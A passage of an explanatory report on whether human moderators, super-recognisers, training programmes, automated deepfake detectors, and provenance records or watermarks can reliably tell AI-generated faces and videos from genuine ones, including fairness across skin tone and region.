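The data don't show how often the notes were right. Chrysidis and colleagues classified posts partly by the wording of the notes, so a genuine photograph that a contributor wrongly called AI-generated could count as AI-made. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) also relies on notes to identify AI-made posts from the two years to January 2025. It cites earlier research showing that notes are accurate, but that research is not a test of notes on synthetic faces.

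About one in ten notes on AI-made images named a particular AI system, most often Grok, the chatbot built into X. Some notes linked to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. If raters on both sides trust the same chatbot, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chatbot's answer, and they may all repeat its error, as Groh and colleagues' participants did with the Kim Jong-un video.

### Meta's version

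Meta displays very few notes for its number of users. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the American midterm elections. Meta confirmed an average of about 240 a day. A quarter concerned US politics, and many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

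*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an earlier analysis of posts that Agence France-Presse's American fact-checkers had debunked since April 2025. Corrective notes appeared on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its American fact-checking programme, and that its notes need time to become established. The low coverage and the higher total can both be true if users annotate different posts from the ones professionals choose. The debunked posts covered many subjects, so the 3.0% is not an estimate for synthetic faces.

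In September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where the notes could eventually replace professional fact-checking. The Oversight Board warned that the notes are not an adequate substitute and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If the deputy governor's province is in Africa or Asia, neither the American programme nor these tests include its residents.

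Meta's notes are also hard for outsiders to study. According to Mantzarlis, the Oversight Board understood Meta to have promised as much data as X releases, including the ratings for each note. So far Meta publishes only a page of about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Researchers therefore can't look for proposed notes that failed, such as one that people who knew the face supported but other raters ignored.

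## Would more diverse, better selected or better trained reviewers do better?

A platform that wants better judgements of faces could hire more people like the moderator's colleague, who grew up in the deputy governor's province. It could also test its reviewers and send suspicious faces to those who score best, or teach its current reviewers what to look for.

### What a more diverse team could add

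A diverse team might do better for three reasons. People who grew up among a group's faces may notice more in them. People who know a place can recognise its politicians, understand its languages and tell its districts' accents apart. And people with different backgrounds may make different mistakes, and so be able to correct one another. The colleague might bring all three advantages, but they don't always go together. A woman whose parents left the province before she was born may speak its language perfectly but have grown up among other faces. A foreign journalist who has covered the province for ten years knows its politics but first saw its people as an adult.

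The evidence on perceptual experience is thin. The silicone-mask experiment and the American survey suggest an own-group advantage of five to seven percentage points, but both have serious gaps. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a quarter of the faces were non-White, and participants tended to detect the non-White synthetic faces more easily whatever their own ethnicity. That looks more like a weakness of the generator than a benefit of experience, although the figures are only descriptive and most participants were White. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and describe the findings on ethnicity as mixed. The only study they cite in favour of an effect is Khan and colleagues' experiment with ten people.

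None of these studies reports whether viewers from different groups make different mistakes. Accuracy alone can't show this, because two groups that are both right 60% of the time could be failing on the same faces or on different ones. There is slightly better evidence that people with different skills make different mistakes. In Dunn, White and colleagues' *Too good to be true* (2026), super-recognisers were suspicious of very average faces, whereas ordinary viewers, according to PsyPost, often assumed that older-looking faces were real. People who rely on different clues should sometimes catch each other's mistakes, even if they come from the same group.

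### The case for local knowledge

No experiment described here compares moderators who know a place with moderators who don't. But the argument for local knowledge is stronger than the argument for perceptual experience, because local knowledge doesn't depend on flaws in the face. A better generator can remove the flaws from the deputy governor's skin and teeth, though the fake may still show him in a building that closed last year, speaking in another district's accent, or announcing something that only the electoral office can announce. To avoid such mistakes, a forger would have to know the province about as well as the reviewer does.

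Even rare clues of this kind can be very useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a local reviewer notices a wrong accent in 20% of fake videos and mistakenly hears one in 1% of genuine videos. Noticing a wrong accent would then multiply the odds that a video is fake by 20. When a participant in Ivory and colleagues' study called a face synthetic, the odds rose by a factor of only about 2.2. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for accents, but the example shows how a local reviewer could be valuable without being any better at judging faces.

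In 2022, somebody posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with the mayors of several European cities. Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024), who describe the impersonation as a deepfake, recount that Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, became suspicious about 15 minutes into the call because the supposed Klitschko had begun to raise controversial subjects concerning Ukrainian refugees. Until then, the face had apparently seemed acceptable to her. Officials then confirmed the deception through diplomatic channels.

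Local reviewers may also have favourable or hostile opinions of the people they recognise. Somoray and colleagues describe a study in which participants doubted a video more if the statement seemed out of character, whether or not the video was genuine. In another, people who considered Donald Trump or Barack Obama dangerous were more likely to call real videos of him fake, while people who trusted him were less likely to recognise a deepfake.

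A platform could reduce this problem by asking local reviewers for facts that others can check, such as "The electoral office sets the closing time", rather than for a verdict. Such facts are useful whoever supplies them. An impression such as "He would never say that" is much weaker evidence, since people who had only transcripts of presidential speeches were barely better than chance at spotting the invented ones.

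### Sending faces to reviewers from the same group

A platform could try to use perceptual experience by sending each face to a reviewer of the same race. If the own-group advantage is about six percentage points, that is roughly 0.3 in d′ for viewers who are close to guessing. Individuals differ by much more. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, point out that d′ in Miller and colleagues' experiment ranged from about −2 to about 2. Those participants were all White Americans judging White faces, so the entire range comes from one group judging its own faces. Some of the range is chance, because each person judged only 100 faces, but a platform that knew only a reviewer's race would still have little idea how well that reviewer would do.

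The best argument for sending pictures to reviewers from the same province as the person depicted is that it might reduce false accusations. The students in York and Kyoto mistook real faces for masks far more often when the faces were of another race. If moderators are similarly suspicious of unfamiliar-looking people, reviewers from the same province could be less likely to judge a genuine resident fake, even if they caught no more fakes. However, nobody has shown that the effect carries over to pictures on a screen.

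Routing pictures to reviewers by race would also be hard to do fairly. Someone or some software would have to guess the race of the person in each picture, and there is no right answer for an invented person. The platform would need to record its employees' race and assign work accordingly, which employment law may forbid in some countries.

Routing images to reviewers from the group depicted could also concentrate harmful material on a few people. Suppose 100 reviewers share 10,000 abusive sexual images a month, and a fifth of the images show women from a group that only five of the reviewers belong to. If the platform assigns the images at random, each reviewer sees 100. If it routes them by group, each of the five sees 400 and everybody else sees about 84. The five would see only abuse of women from their own group, who might resemble their relatives. Their queue would also be the slowest,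 which is serious where reports can close unread after 48 hours.

A shared racial label may bring no relevant experience, let alone a shared language, as the example of Lagos and the Ethiopian highlands showed. Routing by language and region would be more useful and wouldn't require anyone to guess a race. It would still need limits on how much abusive material each reviewer sees, because a small regional team can become overloaded in the same way.

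### Are super-recognisers better?

A platform that selected reviewers by ability could start with super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Dunn and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people, who were motivated and somewhat better than average with faces. Everyone judged 200 faces, half of them photographs of White adults and half synthetic faces matched to them. The researchers had removed synthetic faces with obvious flaws.

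The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the comparison group 50.7%, a difference of about 7 percentage points. Their advantage over a more typical sample was 15 points, which implies that the typical sample scored about 42%, close to the 41% that Nightingale and Farid's participants scored on White faces. A platform that used super-recognisers instead of its existing staff might therefore gain more than 7 points, if its staff are as easily misled as typical participants.

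The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. The reported effect size of 0.55 standard deviations means a randomly chosen super-recogniser would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 65% of the time. UNSW also stresses that some people in the comparison group beat some of the super-recognisers.

An accuracy of 57.3% is also too low to be much use on its own. If super-recognisers are equally accurate with both kinds of face, a flag from one of them multiplies the odds that a face is synthetic by only about 1.3. They also have the advantage of being more accurate when they are more confident, so they could decline to judge the faces they were unsure about. Pooling the answers of eight people improved the super-recognisers' accuracy but not that of the comparison group, who were nearly guessing. Eight independent judges with the super-recognisers' accuracy would be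 right about 66% of the time.

Super-recognisers' advantage may not extend to video. Ramon and colleagues used clips from the Facebook collection, which consists mainly of face swaps, and combined new results with those of earlier participants. In one test, 193 people picked the deepfake from each pair of clips, and in another, 132 people judged clips one at a time. More than half the participants in each test were super-recognisers, but they were not reliably better than the others in either test. Among Berlin police officers, scores on a demanding face recognition test were almost unrelated to deepfake detection, with correlations of 0.12 for pairs and −0.03 for single clips.

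This is weaker evidence than it sounds. On single clips the super-recognisers did slightly better (p = 0.046), but the difference missed the much stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were making many comparisons. They also acknowledge that showing no difference would require another kind of statistical test. Still, any advantage was evidently small. They suggest that movement may have given everyone enough information. Another possibility is that super-recognisers detect invented faces by noticing how average they look, whereas a face swap copies the features of a real person, who may not look average. If so, super-recognisers could help with the young woman's profile picture but not with the deputy governor's video.

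It is also unclear how super-recognisers would do with faces from his province. The extended Cambridge Face Memory Test, which Gray and colleagues used to identify super-recognisers, contains only White men's faces, and Dunn and colleagues showed only White faces. "Super-recogniser" may therefore often mean someone exceptional with White faces. In Wang and colleagues' identity tasks, people who were good with own-race faces tended to be good with other-race faces too. A White super-recogniser would probably still do somewhat better than other White reviewers, but might do no better than an ordinary resident who grew up among those faces. None of these experiments on synthetic faces made that comparison.

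Super-recognisers might be more useful to platforms for identity judgements, such as checking whether a woman who reports an intimate image is the woman in it. But Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards answering "same person". Trained forensic examiners were about as accurate but slower, and had no such bias. A super-recogniser would therefore seldom turn away a genuine victim, but might accept a false claim from somebody who looked similar. Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super‐recognizers*, warned that there was not yet evidence that high laboratory scores carry over directly to performance at work, and their simulations predicted only modest gains.

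### Testing for the skill itself

Face recognition may not be the best ability to test. Chow and colleagues gave 250 Americans a new test in which they saw a photograph and a StyleGAN face side by side for 1.5 seconds and picked the real one. The participants also took two tests of face recognition and two of object recognition, which used unfamiliar computer-made objects to measure how well they could tell similar things apart. Detection had a correlation of 0.20 with face recognition and 0.22 with object recognition. Once the statistical model allowed for measurement error and the overlap between the two abilities, only object recognition predicted detection. Neither experience with AI nor confidence predicted it.

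The correlation of 0.22 between object recognition and detection scores suggests that good detectors are generally good at noticing small visual differences. It is too weak to help much with hiring, since object recognition accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's raw scores.

The test of detection itself was a much better guide. When 100 of the participants repeated it a week later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.70. If scores follow a normal distribution, these correlations give a rough idea of what a platform would gain by choosing the top tenth of its reviewers on each test:

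| Test used to choose reviewers | Correlation with detection | Expected advantage over the average reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 0.20 | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Object recognition | 0.22 | 0.39 standard deviations |
| Detection of synthetic faces | 0.70 | 1.23 standard deviations |

If reviewers vary about as much as Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants did, an own-group advantage of six percentage points would equal about half a standard deviation. Choosing reviewers by a face or object test would gain slightly less than that, and choosing them by a detection test would gain more than twice as much. A detection test would also identify good reviewers in every group without recording anyone's race.

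The last row of the table is probably optimistic, because participants saw the same faces both times and may have reacted to each one the same way. Chow and colleagues chose an older generator so that the test would not be too hard, and they leave open whether people who do well on it would do well with newer fakes. A platform would have to keep replacing the faces in its test and include genuine pictures from every region it covers, because otherwise it might select people who are good at judging American snapshots.

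### Lessons about flaws

The simplest training shows people the mistakes that generators make. Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute lesson in experiments with 664 people, 283 of them super-recognisers. Participants saw six synthetic faces with notes pointing out flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and skin. They then judged ten practice faces with feedback and looked at the examples again. In the main test, some participants judged StyleGAN3 faces and photographs one at a time, while others picked the synthetic face from each pair.

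| | Synthetic faces detected | d′ for single faces | Correct choices in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Ordinary viewers, lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

The rows show different people, not the same people before and after the lesson. Ordinary viewers who took the lesson detected many more synthetic faces than those who didn't, but they still couldn't tell them from photographs. Their d′ and response bias imply that they also called about half of the photographs synthetic. They were therefore guessing, whereas viewers without the lesson were misled. This improvement has little practical value for a moderator, and people who had taken the lesson spent almost twice as long on each face.

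The trained super-recognisers did best, judging about 64% of single faces correctly. Without that training, Ivory and colleagues' participants did about as well on Adobe Firefly faces, so the choice of synthetic faces can evidently matter as much as selection and training combined. Gray and colleagues attribute their participants' low scores to StyleGAN3 being more advanced than StyleGAN2, but Guo and colleagues' untrained participants found StyleGAN3 faces easier. The researchers' choice of pictures may explain the difference, since Gray and colleagues excluded any face with glasses, a hat or another person in the background.

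Other lessons about flaws in synthetic faces have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues note that Nightingale and Farid raised accuracy by about 10% with a short lesson and feedback after every face. They also report that Bray and colleagues tested three kinds of training and found no statistically significant difference. Trained participants scored around 60% and untrained ones 51%, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that training fails.

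Somoray and colleagues found that training programmes with examples worked better than written tips, especially when people also practised and received feedback. Tips such as looking for skin that is too smooth mostly failed. Neither warning people about the dangers of deepfakes nor paying them for right answers improved detection. The review covers fakes of real people, mostly videos, and excludes invented faces.

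In two experiments with morphed faces, a lesson improved detection in one but not the other. Somoray and colleagues point out that the successful experiment gave feedback after each picture. Gray and colleagues point out that it used morphs with visible flaws, such as blurred hair, which the other team had removed. The experiments differed in both respects, so both explanations fit and it is hard to tell why the lesson worked.

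### Lessons about the whole face

Flaws also do not remain useful clues for long. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026) notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove them.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to use their overall impression of a face. According to *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, 45 participants rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were synthetic but not how the six qualities differed between synthetic and real faces, so participants had to work that out from the examples.

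In one test, participants saw two photographs and one synthetic face, none of which had appeared in the training, and had to pick the synthetic one. Average accuracy rose from 40% before training to 80% after it, compared with 33% for guessing, and every participant improved. People who took the test twice without training showed no comparable gain, so practice with the test can't explain the improvement. A Canadian team replicated the result, and the training also worked online. MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that the training took less than an hour.

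The newer study shows that people can learn to spot AI faces, at least those made by StyleGAN3, more easily than UNSW's statement about the super-recognisers had suggested a few months earlier. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies. The skill may be easier to learn than expected because many people already see a difference between real and synthetic faces but misread it, as a negative d′ indicates, and so need only learn to reverse their answers.

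del Real, Goetz and Neider (2026), in *Can guided heuristics improve deepfake detection?*, found something that fits this explanation. Their participants rated StyleGAN2 faces and photographs for a quality such as symmetry or unusualness, then used the rating to decide whether each face was real. Those whose ratings differed more between the two kinds of face were usually more accurate. The work is a conference poster, and its summary doesn't say whether guided participants beat unguided ones.

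In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024) tested DISCERN-AI, a training program that combines examples with explicit instructions, on 661 people in four experiments with StyleGAN2 faces. The full session lasts 15 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). Trainees learn that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is more likely to be synthetic and a memorable one more likely to be real. They are also taught to suspect very polished pictures and to ignore smooth skin and smiles. Participants did worse than chance without the training and better than chance with it, including in a surprise test 20 days later.

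### When the generator or the faces change

The 20-day result shows that people can remember such a lesson for a few weeks, but not that the lesson will still be true. DISCERN-AI's advice to ignore smooth skin suits StyleGAN2 faces, but a reviewer who followed it would disregard one of the most common flaws that Guo and colleagues' annotators found in Stable Diffusion portraits.

Overall impressions may help reviewers spot synthetic faces for longer than individual flaws will, because generators learn from many faces and tend to produce typical ones. But a forger can prompt a newer generator for a crooked nose or an odd expression. Dawel and colleagues say they don't yet have evidence that their method works with other generators or that its benefits last.

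Lessons of this kind could also go wrong with faces from unfamiliar groups. They depend on the reviewer noticing what makes a face distinctive or memorable, which people find hard with other-race faces. Researchers in Toronto reconstructed how participants saw such faces, and the reconstructions looked more average than the faces themselves. A moderator who has learned to take an average, forgettable face as a sign of a fake might therefore judge more of the deputy governor's real constituents to be fake. But their faces would also look less familiar to her, and in DISCERN-AI, unfamiliarity counts as a sign that a face is real. The two effects might cancel out, but no experiment described here has tested this.

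None of these researchers set out to test whether training reduces the other-race effect in authenticity judgements. Gray and colleagues found no clear difference in how much their lesson helped with White and non-White synthetic faces, so a lesson about flaws would probably leave any existing gap in place. Lengthy training helps adults tell other-race faces apart, but it teaches them to distinguish identities, which might not help them spot fakes.

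A platform could address several of these problems by mixing faces it knows to be real or synthetic into its reviewers' ordinary work and telling them afterwards whether they were right. These would include synthetic faces from current generators and genuine pictures from the regions the reviewers cover. Reviewers would get the feedback that the Sydney passport officers rarely had, and the platform would learn which reviewers were good at judging which faces. If the moderator kept mistaking real people from the deputy governor's province for synthetic ones, she and her employer could find out.

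## Can software and provenance records make up for what reviewers cannot see?

The moderator could also run the deputy governor's video through an automated detector, software that estimates how likely an image or video is to be synthetic. Developers usually make a detector by training a neural network on labelled examples of real and synthetic media. It can use statistical traces in the pixels that people can't see, and it isn't affected by fatigue. Other tools check for evidence of where the file came from instead of analysing the face.

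### Detectors and people on the same material

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, compared people with detectors in two studies. In the first, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2. In the second, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips from the Facebook collection, half of them fake. The researchers ran two existing detectors on each kind of material, and the table shows the better detector's results for each.

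| | Genuine items accepted | Synthetic items detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, still faces | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Detector, still faces | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| People, video | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Detector, video | 14% | 83% | 49% |

The other two detectors scored 79% on still faces and 39% on video.

An accuracy of 97% would help a moderator a great deal. If one face in a hundred were synthetic, about a quarter of the faces this detector flagged would be synthetic, compared with 2% of those flagged by reviewers as accurate as Ivory and colleagues' participants. But StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, and the researchers chose detectors that earlier work had found good at spotting the traces GANs leave, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect a portrait from a current diffusion model.

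On video, the better detector flagged 86% of the genuine clips and 83% of the fakes as fake, so it did not separate the two. That detector was about seven years old. Neither video detector had trained on the Facebook collection, which made the test harder but more realistic, since a moderator can't choose videos that resemble a detector's training data. One of the researchers told the University of Florida that people probably did better on video because it gives them more cues.

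### Videos from ordinary phones

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested many more detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. Their interest began when a US judge sent them a video of himself chopping wood and asked for a deepfake. Detectors failed to classify the face-swapped versions correctly, perhaps because the camera moved a lot and the judge's face was often small or partly hidden.

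The researchers trained 95 versions of 32 detector designs and compared them with 200 people on two sets of 1,000 videos. One set came from YouTube and mostly showed clear, front-facing faces. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home on their own devices, drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers made face swaps from the recordings. They also pooled the judgements, giving more weight to people and detectors that had done well on other videos.

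| Accuracy | YouTube videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both pools combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Each person watched 60 videos, so only about six people rated each one. Their pooled accuracy on the home videos was still about what a majority vote of five independent judges would achieve if each were right 78% of the time. People must have made fairly different mistakes on these videos, unlike the viewers in earlier experiments, who tended to misjudge the same photographs.

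Despite the paper's title, adding the detectors did not improve accuracy on the home videos. It did reduce confident errors, from 1% of those videos with people's pooled scores to none with the combined scores. The researchers defined a confident error as a score more than 0.7 from the truth on a scale from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake). The reduction is partly a result of averaging. If people give a fake a score of 0.2 and the detectors give it 0.5, the average is 0.35. That is still wrong, but the error falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and no longer counts as confident.

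People and detectors made different kinds of mistakes. Only the people were confidently wrong on eight home videos, all of them fakes, and only the detectors were confidently wrong on seven, all of them genuine. A moderator who is about to accept a video could therefore treat a detector's flag as a reason to look again. She would learn little more from the detector's confidence, because on the home videos the detectors' confidence averaged 0.82 when they were right and 0.80 when they were wrong. People's confidence averaged 0.90 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong.

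Detectors were also more sensitive than people to noise and colour balance. Both detectors and people did better when the face filled more of the picture. In the YouTube set, people's accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, so a distant shot of a man at a lectern would be hard for both the moderator and her software.

### How one threshold can treat groups differently

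People find faces from unfamiliar groups harder to recognise, and a detector trained mostly on some groups might have similar trouble with others. Researchers check for this by measuring the shares of genuine and synthetic pictures that a detector flags in each group, then comparing the groups.

Suppose a detector scores pictures from 0 to 100 and a platform flags everything above 50. Synthetic faces from groups A and B both score 70 on average. Genuine photographs average 30 in group A but 40 in group B, perhaps because the detector has seen fewer of them. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, the platform gets these results:

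| Group and threshold | Genuine pictures flagged | Synthetic pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 50 | 9% | 91% |
| B, threshold 50 | 25% | 91% |
| B, threshold 55 | 16% | 84% |
| B, threshold 60 | 9% | 75% |

With a single threshold, the platform wrongly accuses nearly three times as many people in group B as in group A. Raising the threshold for group B to 60 makes false accusations equally common in both groups, but the platform then misses a quarter of the fakes that show group B. A compromise threshold of 55 maximises the share of fakes caught minus the share of genuine pictures flagged. No threshold makes the detector as good for group B as for group A, because its scores for genuine and synthetic faces overlap more in group B.

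A fairness test that only compares the share of each group's pictures that the platform flags can miss this, because it doesn't account for which pictures are genuine. A platform could pass the test by flagging fakes of one group and genuine pictures of the other.

### Results by skin tone and gender

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, cite a 2021 study by Trinh and Liu in which one detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of genuine pictures of women as fake, compared with 7.7% for men. The study also found that detectors caught a smaller share of fakes of people of African descent, by about 5 to 11 percentage points.

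Most newer results come from one very large dataset. For *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected 1.2 million synthetic faces and 400,000 genuine ones, used software to label their skin tone, gender and age, and tested 12 detectors. Most had excellent overall scores but still flagged 11% to 20% of the genuine faces as synthetic. They flagged genuine pictures of women more often than those of men, even though the dataset contains similar numbers of each.

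The results for skin tone conflict. The text of the paper reports that detectors flag lighter-skinned people more often, and attributes this to the shortage of very light skin in the data (about 1% of the faces). But according to the caption of the accompanying figure, light-skinned women have the lowest rate of false flags. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) divided the same dataset into six groups by gender and skin tone, and found the most false flags among dark-skinned women and men. With one detector, the rate was 33% in the worst group and about 9% in the best.

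Darker skin therefore seems more likely to be the disadvantage in this dataset, though the size of the gap is uncertain. For the detector with the 24-point spread in false flags, Ezeakunne and colleagues' main table lists the largest gap in either error rate as 17.6 points. By their definition, that figure should be at least 24.

Light-skinned people were the rarest in the data, so if dark-skinned people do fare worst, a shortage of examples can't be the whole reason. Nor can a shortage easily explain the higher rate for women. Ezeakunne and colleagues suspect that detectors, like many human viewers, use skin texture as a sign that a face is fake, which could count against people wearing makeup. Their evidence is a set of maps, made from only one picture per group, showing which parts of the picture influenced each detector.

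Training a detector differently can shrink the gap. Ezeakunne and colleagues sampled the six groups more evenly and penalised the detector for unequal false flags. Its false-flag rate then stayed below 3.4% in every group, with a spread of 1.5 points. But the gaps reappeared when they tested four of the dataset's video sources separately. The largest difference between groups in either error rate ranged from 6 points on one source to 24 on another.

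Some of the same researchers also tried setting a separate threshold for each group. In *FYC*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) first adjusted existing detectors to make their false flags more equal across groups, then chose each group's threshold the way the compromise of 55 was chosen in the example. This reduced the largest gap in error rates by 38% to 70%, depending on the detector. But a platform can only use this method if it knows which group each person it checks belongs to, and an invented person doesn't belong to any group.

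Brown and Russell adjust the detector's score without group labels, using a numerical description of the face from face recognition software. They report smaller gaps and better accuracy, but the *FYC* paper describes the same numbers as a marginal improvement on familiar material and a loss of fairness on new material.

### When the real and fake videos show the same people

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *FairTalking-Bench*, a test with equal numbers of Asian, Black, Indian and White people, balanced by gender and age. Its 23,712 fakes are talking-head videos, each generated from one photograph and a sound recording. The researchers measured how often each detector rated a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine video, so guessing would score 50%. Without retraining, 15 of 17 existing detectors scored below 72%, and the best scored 81%.

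Retraining four detectors on this material raised their scores to nearly 100%, and balanced training data narrowed most of the gaps between groups. For one detector, the largest gap in error rates fell from 22 points to 11. These figures are imprecise because the test set contains only about 300 genuine videos, or six for each combination of race, gender and age.

The retrained detectors failed when Wu and colleagues made fakes of the same people who appeared in the genuine videos. One detector's score fell to 46%, from 99.98% in the main test, where the fakes showed different people. When the researchers repeated the check with new recordings of 126 volunteers, all four detectors scored between 38% and 50%.

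Wu and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned whose faces were real and whose were fake. The detectors may also have learned to recognise the sources, because the original fakes came from Flickr portraits and the genuine videos from other collections. Neither cue would help the moderator, because a forger who changes the deputy governor's lips starts with real footage of him, so the fake and the genuine video show the same man in the same room.

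### Tools in the places that need them

WITNESS has tried to find out how detectors perform outside the laboratory. Since March 2023, its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has connected journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts who analyse suspicious material. WITNESS lists cases from India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia, some involving elections and others armed conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* reports that the organisation's partners lack timely, reliable and trustworthy detection tools.

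Writing for WITNESS, anlen (2024) uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between a tool's technical scores and its practical value, and says the gap is worst in the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). The evidence comes from casework, so it can show how tools fail but not how often. People send the force material they already find hard to judge, and a detector would probably do worse on it than on an average post.

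The home-video experiment gives one good reason to believe the claim, because detectors performed poorly on the sort of footage that witnesses record on phones. Language may be another problem for tools that also analyse speech. An experiment could separate these causes by running the same detectors on matched recordings from several regions, made with the same phones and generators.

WITNESS (2025) wants developers to judge tools by more than accuracy. Its criteria include whether the people who need a tool can access it, whether it explains its results, and whether it keeps working as generators change. An explanation would be particularly useful to the moderator, because if a detector reports only "87% fake", she can't tell whether it found an altered mouth or reacted to a cheap camera.

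### Do reviewers use advice well?

A detector's score only helps if the reviewer follows it when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested this with 295 people and 80 faces from Nightingale and Farid's set. Beside each face, participants saw a prediction of whether it was real or synthetic. Half the participants believed the predictions came from AI, and the other half believed they came from people. In fact, the researchers had invented the predictions and made exactly half of them wrong.

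Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Overall, they were right 66% of the time, about the same as the 67% earlier viewers scored on these faces without advice. The supposed source of the advice made no reliable difference.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, because they followed it more often when it was correct. But someone who never read the predictions and judged the faces correctly 67% of the time would show the same pattern, agreeing with 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the wrong ones. Participants agreed with 3.5 more correct predictions and 4.1 more wrong ones than that person would, so good and bad advice swayed them about equally. Correct advice raised accuracy from 67% to 76% and wrong advice lowered it to 57%, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

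The 67% comes from different people, and the researchers chose faces that those people had judged fairly well. New viewers without advice might have scored slightly lower, so the advice may have helped a little more than this calculation suggests.

The paper also reports a bias towards "real", but this is probably a mislabelled tendency to follow advice. The paper counts correct answers as hits when the advice was right, and incorrect answers as false alarms when the advice was wrong. In both cases the participant agreed with the advice. The agreement rates above give a c of −0.26, close to the reported −0.28.

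Suppose people followed every adviser to the same extent as these participants did. Their accuracy would then be:

accuracy = 57% + 19% × (share of advice that is right)

A detector's advice would have to be right more than 54% of the time to help people, and the average detector in the home-video experiment was right 53.7% of the time. Even with advice from a detector that was right 97% of the time, people would be right only about 75% of the time, so a platform would do better to use the detector alone for that kind of face.

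People would probably rely more on a tool that had been accurate before. That would improve their accuracy on familiar material but reduce it when the tool failed, as happened when a wrong estimate misled Groh and colleagues' participants about the Kim Jong-un video. Pearson's participants who said they always used the advice scored 62%, while those who said they ignored it scored 70%. A platform could reduce the risk by asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the detector's score, and by telling them how often the detector has been right on similar footage.

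### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is data attached to or embedded in a file that describes the file's origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a hash that changes if anyone alters the image data. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An editing program can add its own signed record that lists the changes and refers to the earlier record. A generator can also sign its pictures as AI-made.

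A provenance record works equally well for a Hollywood actor and for a polling clerk whom nobody on the team has seen before. It also doesn't depend on how well the generator draws skin. But a valid record only proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Somebody could play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a camera that signs its files, and the record would still be valid.

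At present, a missing camera record is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. Most phones don't sign their pictures, screenshots don't keep the record, and many platforms strip it from uploads. If, to use invented figures, 5% of genuine pictures and 1% of fakes reached the moderator with a valid record, the lack of one would multiply the odds that a picture is fake by only about 1.04 (99% divided by 95%).

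That would change if signing became normal. If 90% of genuine pictures had a record, a missing record would multiply the odds that a picture was fake by almost ten. Reviewers would have good statistical grounds to doubt anyone who used an old phone or had removed the record for safety, such as a protester who didn't want the police to identify the camera. If signing phones spread more slowly in the deputy governor's province than in richer places, its residents could be falsely accused more often than they are now, because fewer of their genuine pictures would have records.

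### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID, for example, uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another to detect the resulting pattern. People can't see the changes. The pattern can survive a screenshot, a crop or moderate compression, but heavier editing may destroy it.

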